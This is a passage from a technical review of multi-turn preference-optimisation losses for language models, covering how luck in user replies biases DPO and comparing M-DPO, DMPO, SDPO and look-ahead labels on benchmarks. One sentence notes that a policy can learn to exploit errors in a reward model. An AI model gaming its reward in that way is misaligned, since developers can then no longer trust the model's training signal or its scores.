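If the next history is certain, the actual value equals the average and the luck term is zero. The values of intermediate histories then cancel within each conversation, so it doesn't matter that the two conversations have different histories. Shi and colleagues' observation about Z(s) is correct but incomplete, because the real obstacle is randomness. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also finds that DPO has no straightforward extension to many steps, and the paper's own derivation assumes deterministic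 transitions.

Xiong and colleagues worked on mathematics problems in which the model writes code and an interpreter returns the output. The same code normally gives the same output, so for them the luck term is zero and the loss above, which they call M-DPO, is valid. The same condition applies to M-KTO, their version of KTO, because it scores a conversation by the same sum. They state plainly that M-DPO is biased when a person or another language model supplies the messages. (A simulated user that always gave the same answer to the same history would remove the bias in training, but the policy would then have learnt to talk to only one user.)

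They also show that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances, where each variance measures how widely V(next history) spreads around its average. Users can therefore phrase an answer in many ways without adding to the luck term, as long as every phrasing leads to the same V(next history).

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented for illustration. A user sends a first message, and the policy can either ask a question or answer at once. Asking leads to a final reward of 10 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise, depending on what the user says next. Answering at once always gives 6. After a question, the policy has only one possible second reply, so that reply's log-ratio is zero. Each preference pair contains one conversation where the policy asks and one where it answers at once. A rater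 chooses between them by the Bradley-Terry rule, using the rewards the two conversations actually received, and the data are unlimited.

1. Asking earns 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 on average, so answering at once is better by 0.5.
2. When the question succeeds, it leads by 4 points and the rater prefers it with probability σ(4) = 0.982. When it fails, it trails by 6 points and the probability is σ(−6) = 0.002.
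3. Overall, the rater prefers asking with probability 0.55 × 0.982 + 0.45 × 0.002 = 0.541.
4. The DPO loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the difference in implied reward is 0.541, which gives a difference of +0.165 in favour of asking.

So the policy learns the wrong order, and more data would not correct it. At β = 0.1, a policy that initially asked half the time would end up asking 84% of the time, while the best policy under the same KL penalty would ask only 0.7% of the time. This mistake would lower average reward by about 0.4 points.

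The luck term here is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 after a success and 0 − 5.5 = −5.5 after a failure, which averages to zero. Good and bad luck don't balance in the labels, however. The sigmoid is nearly flat at leads of 4 and 6 points, so a 6-point loss affects the labels only slightly more than a 4-point win, and wins are more frequent.

A squared loss on reward differences doesn't have this problem. Its minimum is at the average difference, 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−6) = −0.5, which is the correct answer. Gao and colleagues rely on this property in their regression method. Two continuations of the same history give an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values, and least squares recovers the mean. But individual differences are noisy, so in the example it would take about 400 pairs to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.25, which is still half the size of the average difference.

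Preference labels can also work if the method accounts for luck. Subtracting the luck term from the two observed leads gives 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 and −6 + 5.5 = −0.5, which is the correct difference in both cases. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the term with a separate value model and using it as an adjustable margin in the loss, though they leave this for future work and note that it makes DPO-style methods less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning. Labels based on each reply's average outcome would also work, since a rater comparing 5.5 with 6 prefers asking with probability σ(−0.5), and DPO would fit −0.5. Shi and colleagues write that in general no loss function can rigorously optimize the objective in changing multi-turn environments. That seems too strong, because a squared loss does so in this simple case.

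The fitted difference of exactly 0.165 also depends on the assumption that there is only one possible second reply. If there were several, training could attribute some of the chance effect of the user's answer to the second reply, raising that reply's probability merely because it tends to follow helpful answers. The loss would still credit the policy for something the user did.

### The same failure in other settings

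Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general result about hidden context, their term for information that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. Least-squares regression instead recovers each option's average utility. In the worked example, the user's answer is the hidden context when the model chooses its first reply. There are only two options, so asking has the higher Borda count because it wins more often.

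Their example is a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most users have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes the information, which helps most users a little but harms a few a great deal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head, so with more than two candidate replies the result may not even follow the majority.

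Similar mistakes occur without any preference labels. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied methods that imitate the actions that preceded a high reward in recorded data. In their gambling task, one action always earns 1 and two others are gambles. A third of the recorded episodes that earned 1 came from a lucky gamble, so a policy trained to repeat those episodes keeps gambling, however much data it has. In their test, such a policy averaged −0.02, while a method that judged actions by the average result of similar behaviour earned the full 1. They note that most standard benchmarks at the time were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem, and they list having a conversation among the tasks with unpredictable outcomes. None of their experiments used a language model.

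Comparing replies to the same history doesn't necessarily help. *Playpen* (2025), a training environment built on conversational games, makes about 10,000 pairs of whole dialogues that start from the same game and about 86,000 pairs that share a history up to a branching point. In the second kind, Z(s) for the branching reply cancels. But if the partner speaks after the branch and the label depends on how the game ends, chance in the partner's replies can still determine which reply is preferred, as in the worked example.

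### A Q-function for tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that DPO can be derived for a sequence of many actions and that it learns a Q-function along the way. Their actions are single tokens. The state is the text so far, and writing a token appends it to that text, so the next state is certain. For the best policy, they find

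β · log-ratio of a token = reward for the token + V(text after it) − V(text before it)

When we add the log-ratios over a reply, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the value of the prompt, which cancels between the two replies. The result is the ordinary DPO loss, because a reply's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities can therefore serve as Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the total reward to follow if the model writes that token and continues as well as possible.

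If this is right, DPO should be able to identify which parts of a reply led to its label, even though the label covers the whole reply. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The model's token log-ratios changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. They report only a handful of examples and call for a larger study.

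They also tried beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. Keeping five raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over keeping one, which fits the idea that the probabilities contain information about future reward. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell.

Rafailov and colleagues show that every reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, and they name conversations as a promising next step for DPO. Gao and colleagues object that the result doesn't carry over to conversations, because it depends on deterministic transitions and a person's next question can be highly random. The proof does assume a tree of texts with no randomness, which supports the objection. A conversation is also a tree, since its history only grows, but the user chooses some of the branches, and those choices can be random.

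The two positions are compatible. The token-level result holds within a single reply, because the user doesn't intervene, and in last-turn training, where the conversation ends with the reply being trained. It fails when the label for an early reply depends on what happened after the user spoke again. An extension needs such labels to reward a good clarifying question.

### How serious the error is

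The sigmoid is almost a straight line for small differences, so good and bad luck nearly cancel out there. Varying the numbers in the worked example shows roughly when the bias matters. Each row assumes the same Bradley-Terry rater, and a positive difference favours asking.

| Chance that the question succeeds | Reward if it succeeds / fails | Reward for answering at once | True difference | Difference DPO fits |
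|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 / 0 | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.045 |
| 0.55 | 4 / 0 | 2.4 | −0.20 | −0.020 |
| 0.55 | 10 / 0 | 6 | −0.50 | +0.165 |
| 0.45 | 20 / 0 | 6 | +3.00 | −0.195 |
| 0.95 | 10 / 0 | 6 | +3.50 | +2.63 |
| 0.95 | 10 / −100 | 6 | −1.50 | +2.63 |

When rewards differ by a point or less, the error is negligible. In the first three rows, which differ only in scale, the order flips once a success is worth about 4.5. The bias can also be against asking questions, as in the fourth row, where asking succeeds less than half the time but yields a very high reward when it does.

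The error is smaller when users are predictable, as long as the rare unexpected reply doesn't do much harm. With a 95% success rate, DPO ranks the responses correctly but somewhat understates the difference between them. If the other 5% of conversations end in disaster, asking becomes the worse choice, but the fit barely changes. The most worrying case is therefore an assistant reply that usually pleases people but occasionally does serious harm.

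Some conversations probably come close to the harmless case. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) trains tool-using assistants on pairs of whole conversations, in which later messages contain either tool output or the user's answers to questions about missing details. If an assistant needs a travel date, nearly any date will do equally well, so the luck term should be small even though the date is hard to predict.

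How developers turn rewards into labels also matters. Many label the higher-scoring conversation as preferred, however small the lead, which is like using very large rewards. In the original football question, asking scores 0.9 with probability 0.95 and −0.1 otherwise, while an immediate guess scores 1 or 0 with equal probability, so asking is better by 0.35 on average. With Bradley-Terry labels, DPO fits a difference of 0.33, which is nearly right. But if the higher score always wins, asking wins only 47.5% of comparisons, because a correct guess avoids the 0.1 penalty for an extra turn and so outscores a successful question. DPO then fits −0.10 and trains the model to guess. Without the penalty, every conversation would score 0 or 1, and the reply that succeeds more often would also win more comparisons, so the order could not flip.

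Evidence from trained models is thin. Gao and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and with REBEL's squared loss, using a simulated user and the final rewards of pairs that branched from recorded histories. Average win rates were 51.6% for DPO and 51.5% for REBEL when they trained only the last reply, where luck plays no part, and 52.7% for DPO and 54.2% for REBEL when they trained replies at any turn. The theory predicts REBEL's lead in the second case, but a 1.5-point difference with 500 test conversations could easily be chance, and the experiment wasn't designed to isolate the luck term.

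## How have the losses been rewritten for whole conversations, and with what results?

The simplest way to rewrite DPO for a conversation is to add up the log-ratios of all the model's replies and leave the rest of the loss unchanged. Later versions give early replies more weight, or keep only the few turns where two conversations diverged. Most of the tests use mathematics problems or agent tasks, in which a program answers the model. *SDPO* has the fullest comparison on dialogue, with simulated partners.

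### Counting only the model's own words

M-DPO scores each conversation in a preference pair by summing the log-ratios of its replies and multiplying by β, then puts the difference between the two scores into DPO's loss. The sums leave out text from the tool or the user.

Suppose a conversation has two replies with log-ratios of +1.5 and −0.5, separated by tool output that the policy predicts better than the reference model does, with a log-ratio of +2. M-DPO sums only the replies' log-ratios, for a total of 1. Code that treats the whole transcript as one long reply gets 3, so it also trains the policy to predict the tool's output. Xiong and colleagues call this single-turn DPO. The derivation doesn't support it, because the tool's true probabilities cancel between policy and reference model, but the policy's own predictions of the tool's output don't.

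M-KTO replaces the single reply's log-ratio in KTO's loss with the same sum. The reference point z₀ becomes the policy's expected divergence from the reference model, added up over all the turns of a conversation. A conversation's length therefore affects how it compares with z₀. If replies typically have a log-ratio of 0.5 and a typical conversation has three of them, z₀ is 1.5. A conversation with six such replies has a total of 3, which is well above the reference point only because the conversation is long.

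Other researchers use the same sum. According to *SDPO*, Song and colleagues use it as the loss in Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), a method for training agents, but do not formally derive the method. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) also sums over the model's turns and leaves the environment's text out of the loss.

### Tests on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues tested both losses on mathematics problems, with the code interpreter's output in place of the user's messages and at most six turns per problem. They started from four models they had fine-tuned on about 510,000 worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they collected 30 new solutions per problem, checked the final answers with a program, and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. They threw out solutions in which the model had ignored an error message and still given the right answer, since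 it had probably memorised that answer. A round typically yielded 15,000 to 20,000 pairs.

Each cell gives percent accuracy first on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and then on MATH, a harder set.

| Starting model | Supervised training only | Single-turn DPO | M-DPO | Single-turn KTO | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 80.6 / 49.0 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
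| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 80.2 / 48.6 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.3 / 46.3 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 85.4 / 52.9 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

The multi-turn version did better in all sixteen comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points for DPO and by 0.4 to 1.6 for KTO. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so one model's accuracy has a standard error of about a point. Some of the individual differences could therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why all sixteen favor the multi-turn version. Single-turn DPO achieved a little over half of M-DPO's average gain over the supervised models. Imitating only the correct solutions helped less, bringing Gemma-1.1-it-7B to just 79.2 and 47.3.

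The single-turn baselines also train on complete solutions, so the comparison measures the effect of masking, not the difference between last-turn and every-turn training. Xiong and colleagues say masking helps partly because badly written code sometimes produced long, strange output, which the unmasked model had to learn to predict. Users seldom write like that, so the benefit may be smaller in conversation.

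None of this work is on dialogue. Unlike a human user, the interpreter is predictable, has no goal of its own and never misunderstands. A program can also check the final answer, which is rarely possible for a chat.

### Several rounds and a moving reference model

Over three rounds of M-DPO, the accuracy of Gemma-1.1-it-7B on GSM8K rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, then 82.5%, then 83.9%. At the start of each round, Xiong and colleagues replaced the reference model with the policy from the previous round. When they kept the supervised model as the reference throughout, final accuracy was 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH, both lower than the version with updated references reached after one round.

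A moving reference model limits how far the policy can change in one round but not how far it can drift in total, so training in effect maximises the reward without a penalty for leaving the starting point. This works well for mathematics, probably because the reward is accurate. In dialogue, the reward usually comes from another model, whose errors the policy can learn to exploit, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The advantage of a moving reference model may therefore not carry over to chat.

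Drift also made the solutions less varied, which left later rounds with less to learn from. A weak penalty (β = 0.01) produced a larger gain in the first round than stronger penalties did, but final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.7%, compared with 83.9% for β = 0.1 and 82.8% for β = 0.5. Including older solutions helped maintain variety. Normally, ten of the thirty solutions per problem came from the previous round's model. When all thirty came from the current policy, accuracy on MATH stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5% instead of 51.2%.

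M-DPO's advantage also shrank when the model had several attempts at each problem and needed only one success. With more than 16 attempts, the trained and untrained models did about equally well. Xiong and colleagues conclude that preference training makes the model produce good solutions more often but doesn't give it new knowledge.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, try to preserve variety by changing the loss. Their method, EntroPO, adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. A conversation's score becomes the sum over replies of

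β · log-ratio + λ · log π(y | s)

At λ = 0, EntroPO is the same as M-DPO. M-DPO's ideal policy keeps two equally good solutions in the same proportion as the reference model, so if one was 1,000 times as likely as the other, it remains so. EntroPO raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + λ), which makes the rarer solution more likely relative to the common one. At the published settings of β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the power is 0.91 and the ratio falls to about 530.

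The tests use SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 43.8% of them after supervised training, 49.8% with the DPO form of EntroPO and 51.6% with the KTO form. With 16 parallel attempts and a procedure for choosing the best one, the two forms reached 57.7% and 59.4%. Yu and colleagues report that the DPO form beat M-DPO even with one attempt and that its lead grew with more attempts, which fits the explanation that M-DPO loses variety. Raising the sampling temperature, a simpler way to vary the output, did not bring comparable gains. The derivation again assumes a deterministic environment, and the tests cover only coding.

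Another addition to the multi-turn DPO loss is a term for imitating the preferred conversation. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* uses it to keep that conversation's probability from falling. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the effect of such a term depended on the starting model. It lowered the fully trained Gemma model's final accuracy on GSM8K from 83.9% to 81.7%. For a model with only 100 steps of supervised training, it raised the accuracy reached after one round from 57.8% to 61.0%. This suggests that the term mainly makes up for missing supervised training rather than correcting a fault in M-DPO.

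### DMPO and the weight of early replies

Shi and colleagues take another route with DMPO (Direct Multi-turn Preference Optimization). Shi and colleagues want to replace the history-dependent Z(s) with a constant, and to get one they change what the KL penalty compares. Instead of the policy's choices at each history, they use its state-action occupancy, the share of all its turns in which the history is s and the reply is y. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later turns count for less:

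d^π(s, y) = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^T) · sum over t of γ^t · P(history s and reply y at turn t)

Here T is the number of turns, and t starts at 0. The derivation has five steps.

1. The new objective is the average reward per turn under d^π, less β times the KL divergence of d^π from the reference model's occupancy d^ref.
2. Its solution is d*(s, y) = d^ref(s, y) · exp( r(s, y) / β ) / Z. This Z adds up over all histories and replies together, so it is one number.
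3. Solving for the reward gives r(s, y) = β · log( d*(s, y) / d^ref(s, y) ) + β · log Z.
4. The Bradley-Terry rule compares the discounted rewards of two conversations. The longer one contains log Z more often, so Shi and colleagues divide each conversation's sum by the sum of its discount weights. Each side then contains log Z exactly once, and it cancels.
5. The user's probabilities cancel between d^π and d^ref. What is left at turn t is the product of the policy's probability ratios for all the replies so far, so the log-ratio of an early reply also appears in every later term.

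Collecting the terms gives the loss

−log σ( β · [ sum of φ(t, T_w) · log-ratio in the preferred conversation − sum of φ(t, T_l) · log-ratio in the rejected one ] )

with φ(t, T) = (γ^t − γ^T) / (1 − γ^T), where T_w and T_l are the two conversations' numbers of turns. For a conversation with three replies and γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. As γ approaches 1 they approach 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and at γ = 0 only the first reply counts. In the three-turn football example, the question about which sport the user means would get full weight and the final answer a third at most. Last-turn training does nearly the opposite.

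Shi and colleagues concede that step 2 has a weakness, because there may be no policy with the occupancy d*. A reply can't be more frequent than the history that comes before it. Suppose a question always leads to the same history, every answer that follows earns a reward of 1, and the question earns nothing. At β = 1, the formula makes the answers 2.7 times as frequent relative to the question as they were before, although each answer must still follow exactly one question. Shi and colleagues call the loss a good approximation. DMPO also doesn't remove the effect of luck. In the worked example of asking a question or answering at once, both relevant replies come first in their conversations and have a weight of 1, so DMPO fits the same wrong difference as M-DPO.

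*SDPO* raises two further objections. The first is that the discount is applied twice, because d^π already contains γ^t when step 4 applies it again. This seems debatable, since the policy is also supposed to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, and a rater might well judge by that sum. The second objection, that dividing by length in step 4 lacks a rigorous proof, is stronger. Dividing by length assumes that raters compare average rewards instead of totals. With γ close to 1, a success worth 1 in the last turn counts as 1 in a one-turn conversation and as 0.25 in a four-turn conversation. Shi and colleagues choose this rule because it makes Z cancel, and they offer no evidence that people judge this way.

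### DMPO on agent tasks

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three simulated environments: WebShop, where an agent buys products that match a description; ScienceWorld, where it carries out school science experiments; and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks. They first fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters on expert trajectories, then let them attempt the training tasks. Each preference pair consisted of the expert's trajectory (preferred) and the model's own attempt (rejected). In the noisy setting, they used attempts full of repeated actions or meaningless words, and in the clean setting they used the rest.

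The table gives average rewards in the noisy setting, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "unseen" tasks differ in kind from the training tasks.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
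| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO beat DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.006, and the largest difference favoured DPO. In the clean setting, Llama-2 with DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop, 0.724 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks and 0.617 on the unseen ones. ETO scored 0.698, 0.685 and 0.611, which is close to DMPO on WebShop and the unseen tasks, and supervised training alone scored 0.631, 0.568 and 0.560. Removing the noisy attempts raised DMPO's scores by 0.033 to 0.105, more than switching from DPO to DMPO did in the noisy setting.

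The clearest evidence for DMPO comes from long failed attempts. Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy ScienceWorld attempts into three groups by length and trained on equal numbers from each. DPO's results fell quickly as the rejected trajectories got longer, while DMPO's held up. They attribute this to DMPO's division by length. The discount may also have helped, since it reduces the influence of late turns and a smaller γ worked best with noisy data. A larger γ worked better with clean data.

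### Training on a segment

*SDPO* (segment-level DPO) looks for the place where a conversation went wrong and trains on a few turns from there, instead of on the whole conversation. Training on a whole failed conversation makes all its replies less likely, including the many harmless ones. A new attempt from the beginning may also score higher only because the partner behaved differently.

The test environment, SOTOPIA, gives two agents a scenario and private goals, as in a negotiation. GPT-4o scores each agent from 0 to 10 on how well it reaches its goal and from −5 to 5 on its relationship with the other agent. Llama-3.1-8B, first trained to imitate GPT-4-turbo, played against itself and against GPT-4o. Each conversation with a goal score below 7 went through the following steps.

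1. GPT-4o picks out the faulty turn, one that mattered for the goal and could have been better.
2. The model plays five new conversations from the history just before that turn.
3. The best of the five becomes the preferred conversation if it beats the original on goal or relationship. Otherwise the pipeline discards the case.
4. GPT-4o selects the segment of the preferred conversation that earned the higher score.
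5. A segment with the same number of turns, from the same starting point in the failed conversation, becomes the rejected one.

This gave 1,019 pairs. Three people checked 40 of them and on average found GPT-4o's choice of the faulty turn correct in 27, ambiguous in 11 and wrong in 2. The loss is the same as M-DPO's, but the sums run only over the segment.

In the reported experiments, turn-level DPO trains only on the first reply that differs between the two conversations. ETO and DMPO train on complete conversations, including new attempts started from the beginning.

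| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Self-play: goal | Self-play: relationship | With GPT-4o: goal | With GPT-4o: relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
| Turn-level DPO | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 3.03 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 3.37 | 8.00 | 2.98 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 |

SDPO also scored highest with GPT-4o-mini as the partner and with Mistral as the trained model. Its lead over ETO is clear in self-play, where both speakers are the trained model, but is only 0.11 points on the goal score with GPT-4o as the partner. DMPO and ETO scored almost the same, so DMPO's weights made no practical difference here. Every figure comes from a single test run. GPT-4o also chose the segments, played one of the partners and scored the outcomes, which might favour a model trained on its choices. All the methods made conversations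 longer, but SDPO still beat the other multi-turn methods when its conversations stopped after ten turns.

The main comparison changes both the data and the length of the training passage, but a further test separates their effects. When the researchers trained on everything after the faulty turn, using SDPO's pairs, the goal score in self-play was 8.19, slightly below ETO's 8.29. Resampling from the faulty turn therefore didn't help by itself. Cutting both sides of each pair to three turns raised the score to 8.40, cutting them to five gave 8.34, and letting GPT-4o choose the length gave 8.56. That last gain is hard to interpret because 89% of the segments GPT-4o chose were three turns long.

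The source of the preferred conversations also affected the result. GPT-4-turbo's conversations scored higher than the model's own, but training on them gave a worse result (8.11 on the same measure, against 8.42). The trained model assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's replies than to the rejected ones, which *SDPO* suggests is the reason.

### Does equal length make Z cancel?

According to *SDPO*, the loss has a rigorous basis when both segments have the same length. The argument uses DMPO's occupancy formula, in which Z is a constant. If both segments have three turns, log Z appears three times on each side and cancels, even though the histories differ after the first reply.

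That much is correct, but it has the same problem that there may be no policy with the required occupancy. The published loss also doesn't follow from the steps before it. The occupancy ratio at each turn contains the log-ratios of all the replies up to that turn, so in a three-turn segment the first reply should count three times, the second twice and the third once. SDPO's loss instead counts each reply once. Applying the substitution consistently gives three times DMPO's weights without discounting (1, 0.67 and 0.33).

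With the ordinary KL penalty on the policy's replies, the answer is different. The best policy satisfies β · log-ratio = Q − V at every turn, and adding this up over a segment gives

β · (sum of log-ratios) = V(history after the segment) − V(history before it) − luck within the segment

Two segments that branch from the same history share the value before the branch, so it cancels. This leaves the difference between the values of the two histories at the ends of the segments, plus luck. The number of turns doesn't appear in the result, so equal length is neither necessary nor enough for the loss to be correct. With a predictable partner, the loss is correct if the label reflects how promising each conversation was at the end of its segment. SDPO's labels come from the final scores, so they meet this condition only approximately.

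The experiments with unequal segments seem at first to support the published argument. Training collapsed, and the model could no longer hold a conversation, when the rejected segment had three turns to the preferred segment's one, or five to its three. When these lengths were reversed, training worked, but less well than with equal segments.

An uncancelled log Z doesn't obviously explain why only one direction fails. A simpler explanation is that the loss sums log-ratios over replies. If the policy lowers the log-ratio of every reply by 2, the gap between preferred and rejected widens by 4 for a pair with one preferred reply and three rejected ones, so training can reduce the loss by making every reply less likely. With three preferred replies and one rejected, the same change narrows the gap by 4. In complete conversations, the preferred side is probably longer in some pairs and shorter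 in others, which would explain why ETO trained normally. The dependence on sums would also fit Shi and colleagues' finding that DPO does worse when the rejected trajectories are long. Equal length may therefore be useful in practice for a reason that has little to do with Z.

However, *SDPO* notes that a rejected segment of fixed length can include harmless replies or miss some of the faulty ones.

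### Averaging over turns

SimPO avoids the problem of sums, because the original method in *SimPO* (2024) averages over tokens. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, average over turns instead. Their loss is

−log σ( β · [ mean log-probability per turn in the preferred trajectory − the same mean in the rejected one ] − required lead )

They also average in their version of DPO, unlike M-DPO. They used both losses to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, to carry out tasks on simulated websites. The tasks arrived one after another, and only the first attempt at each counted. When the small model failed, GPT-4o tried the same task. If GPT-4o succeeded, the two trajectories became a preference pair, which was used to update the small model immediately.

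| Training | MiniWoB, successes out of 125 | TimeWarp, successes out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's successes | 29 | 17 |
| DPO, averaged over turns | 37.5 | 41 |
| SimPO, averaged over turns | 44.5 | 50 |
| GPT-4o itself | 84 | 73 |

SimPO did better on both sets of tasks and used about 35% less training compute, partly because it failed less often and so required fewer updates. Its lead of seven to nine tasks is larger than the reported spread between runs. These are short web tasks, though, and GPT-4o's trajectories on MiniWoB averaged only about three turns.

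Zhang, Cao and colleagues select turns, as SDPO does, but without a judge. They keep the three or four turns of GPT-4o's trajectory that the small model is least likely to generate, and the turns of the failed trajectory that it is most likely to generate. Compared with training on full trajectories from similarly chosen tasks, this changed the number of successes by at most 2.5 and cut training compute by a third to two thirds. Selecting turns therefore didn't clearly improve the model, whereas cutting conversations to a segment did seem to improve it in *SDPO*.

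Applications of ORPO to conversation use its ordinary loss. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) applies it to a small language model in dialogue, with a teacher model's turn as the preferred reply. *ORPO* reports MT-Bench scores of 7.23 and 7.32 out of 10 for two 7-billion-parameter models trained without multi-turn conversations. MT-Bench is largely a static test, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models' replies affect a conversation.

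The next table lists the multi-turn versions of each single-turn loss. A dash means the table has no example, though someone may well have published one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) introduces a Markov-game method that is related to IPO-MD, as both use mirror descent and neither relies on the Bradley-Terry rule. However, it was designed specifically for multi-turn use rather than adapted from the IPO loss.

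| Single-turn loss | Multi-turn version | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | M-DPO | mathematics with a code interpreter; coding agents |
| DPO | ETO | agents; simulated dialogue |
| DPO | DMPO | agents; simulated dialogue |
| DPO | SDPO | simulated dialogue |
| DPO | EntroPO, DPO form | coding agents |
| DPO | DiaTool-DPO | dialogue with tool use |
| KTO | M-KTO | mathematics with a code interpreter; coding agents |
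| KTO | EntroPO, KTO form | coding agents |
| SimPO | average over turns | web agents |
| REBEL | Gao and colleagues' regression | dialogue with a simulated user |
| ORPO | — (ordinary loss on single turns) | dialogue with a small model |
| IPO | — | — |
| SLiC-HF | — | — |
| SPPO | — | — |

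## Can the single-turn loss be kept and only the labels changed?

DPO's ordinary loss needs only two replies to the same history, so it can stay the same if the label reflects the rest of the conversation. A look-ahead label does this by scoring each reply on how conversations tend to go after it. The training code and data format can stay the same too.

### Making a look-ahead label

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, build their preference data as follows.

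1. A language model writes several candidate replies to one history.
2. From each candidate, the conversation continues several times, with another language model playing the user.
3. Each continuation gets a score, and each candidate gets the average of its scores.
4. The candidate with the higher average becomes the preferred reply, and one with a lower average becomes the rejected reply.
5. The preferred reply and the user's answer to it join the history, and the process repeats until the conversation ends.
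6. DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.

Each candidate gets three continuations of at most two further turns. The score of a continuation is

task success − min( λ · tokens, 1 ) + judge's rating

The first term measures task success by comparing the finished work with a reference, for example by running tests on code. The second penalises long conversations. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant was. The average over the continuations estimates the reply's Q-value, but covers only the next two turns.

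In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code straight away, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness favours the code because it looks more complete. Scored on task success alone, both replies get zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. With two turns of look-ahead, the question scores much higher, because the user's answers lead to code that passes every test.

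### Why a better label can be enough

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) give the theoretical case in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. Let Q^π(s, y) be the expected final reward after reply y to history s if the current policy π writes all the later replies. If, at every history, the replies of a new policy π′ have an average Q^π at least as high as those of π, then π′ does at least as well as π over complete conversations.

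This is the classical policy improvement theorem, and for conversations of limited length it can be proved one turn at a time. If π′ writes only the first reply and π writes the rest, the average outcome doesn't fall, by assumption. If π′ also writes the second reply, it may do so from a history that π rarely reaches, but the assumption covers every history, so the average again doesn't fall. Repeating this through the last turn shows that π′ does at least as well as π on average when it writes every reply. The argument holds even though the user is unpredictable, because Q^π already averages over what the user might say.

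Any single-turn method can therefore improve a multi-turn policy if it uses Q^π as its reward. Jiang and colleagues use GRPO, but they extend the theorem to objectives with a KL penalty, which is the kind DPO optimizes. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with Q^π as the reward, and the reference model is the current policy, DPO's exact solution keeps its usual form with Q^π in place of the reward. It therefore shifts probability towards replies with higher Q-values at every history.

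The guarantee requires accurate Q-values for every history and reply, including those that only the new policy produces. If the Q-values are off by up to ε, the guaranteed gain can in the worst case shrink by 2ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount per turn. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 could lower that gain by a full point, which is what an even split earns in one of the paper's negotiation tasks.

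Q^π also depends on the policy. Suppose a model asks which sport the user means and then ignores the answer. In the football example with two equally common sports, asking would average 0.4 and guessing 0.5, so perfectly correct labels would train the model to guess. The model has to learn to use the answer before asking can score higher than guessing, and if it stops asking too soon, it may never get the practice. Developers therefore need to recompute the labels as the policy improves.

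Wu and colleagues' offline data don't meet this condition. GPT-4o served as the assistant in the simulations, but they trained a much smaller policy, Llama-3.1-8B, so the labels measure how useful a question is to GPT-4o. In their online versions, the policy itself takes part in the simulation.

### Labels from the user's answer to a question

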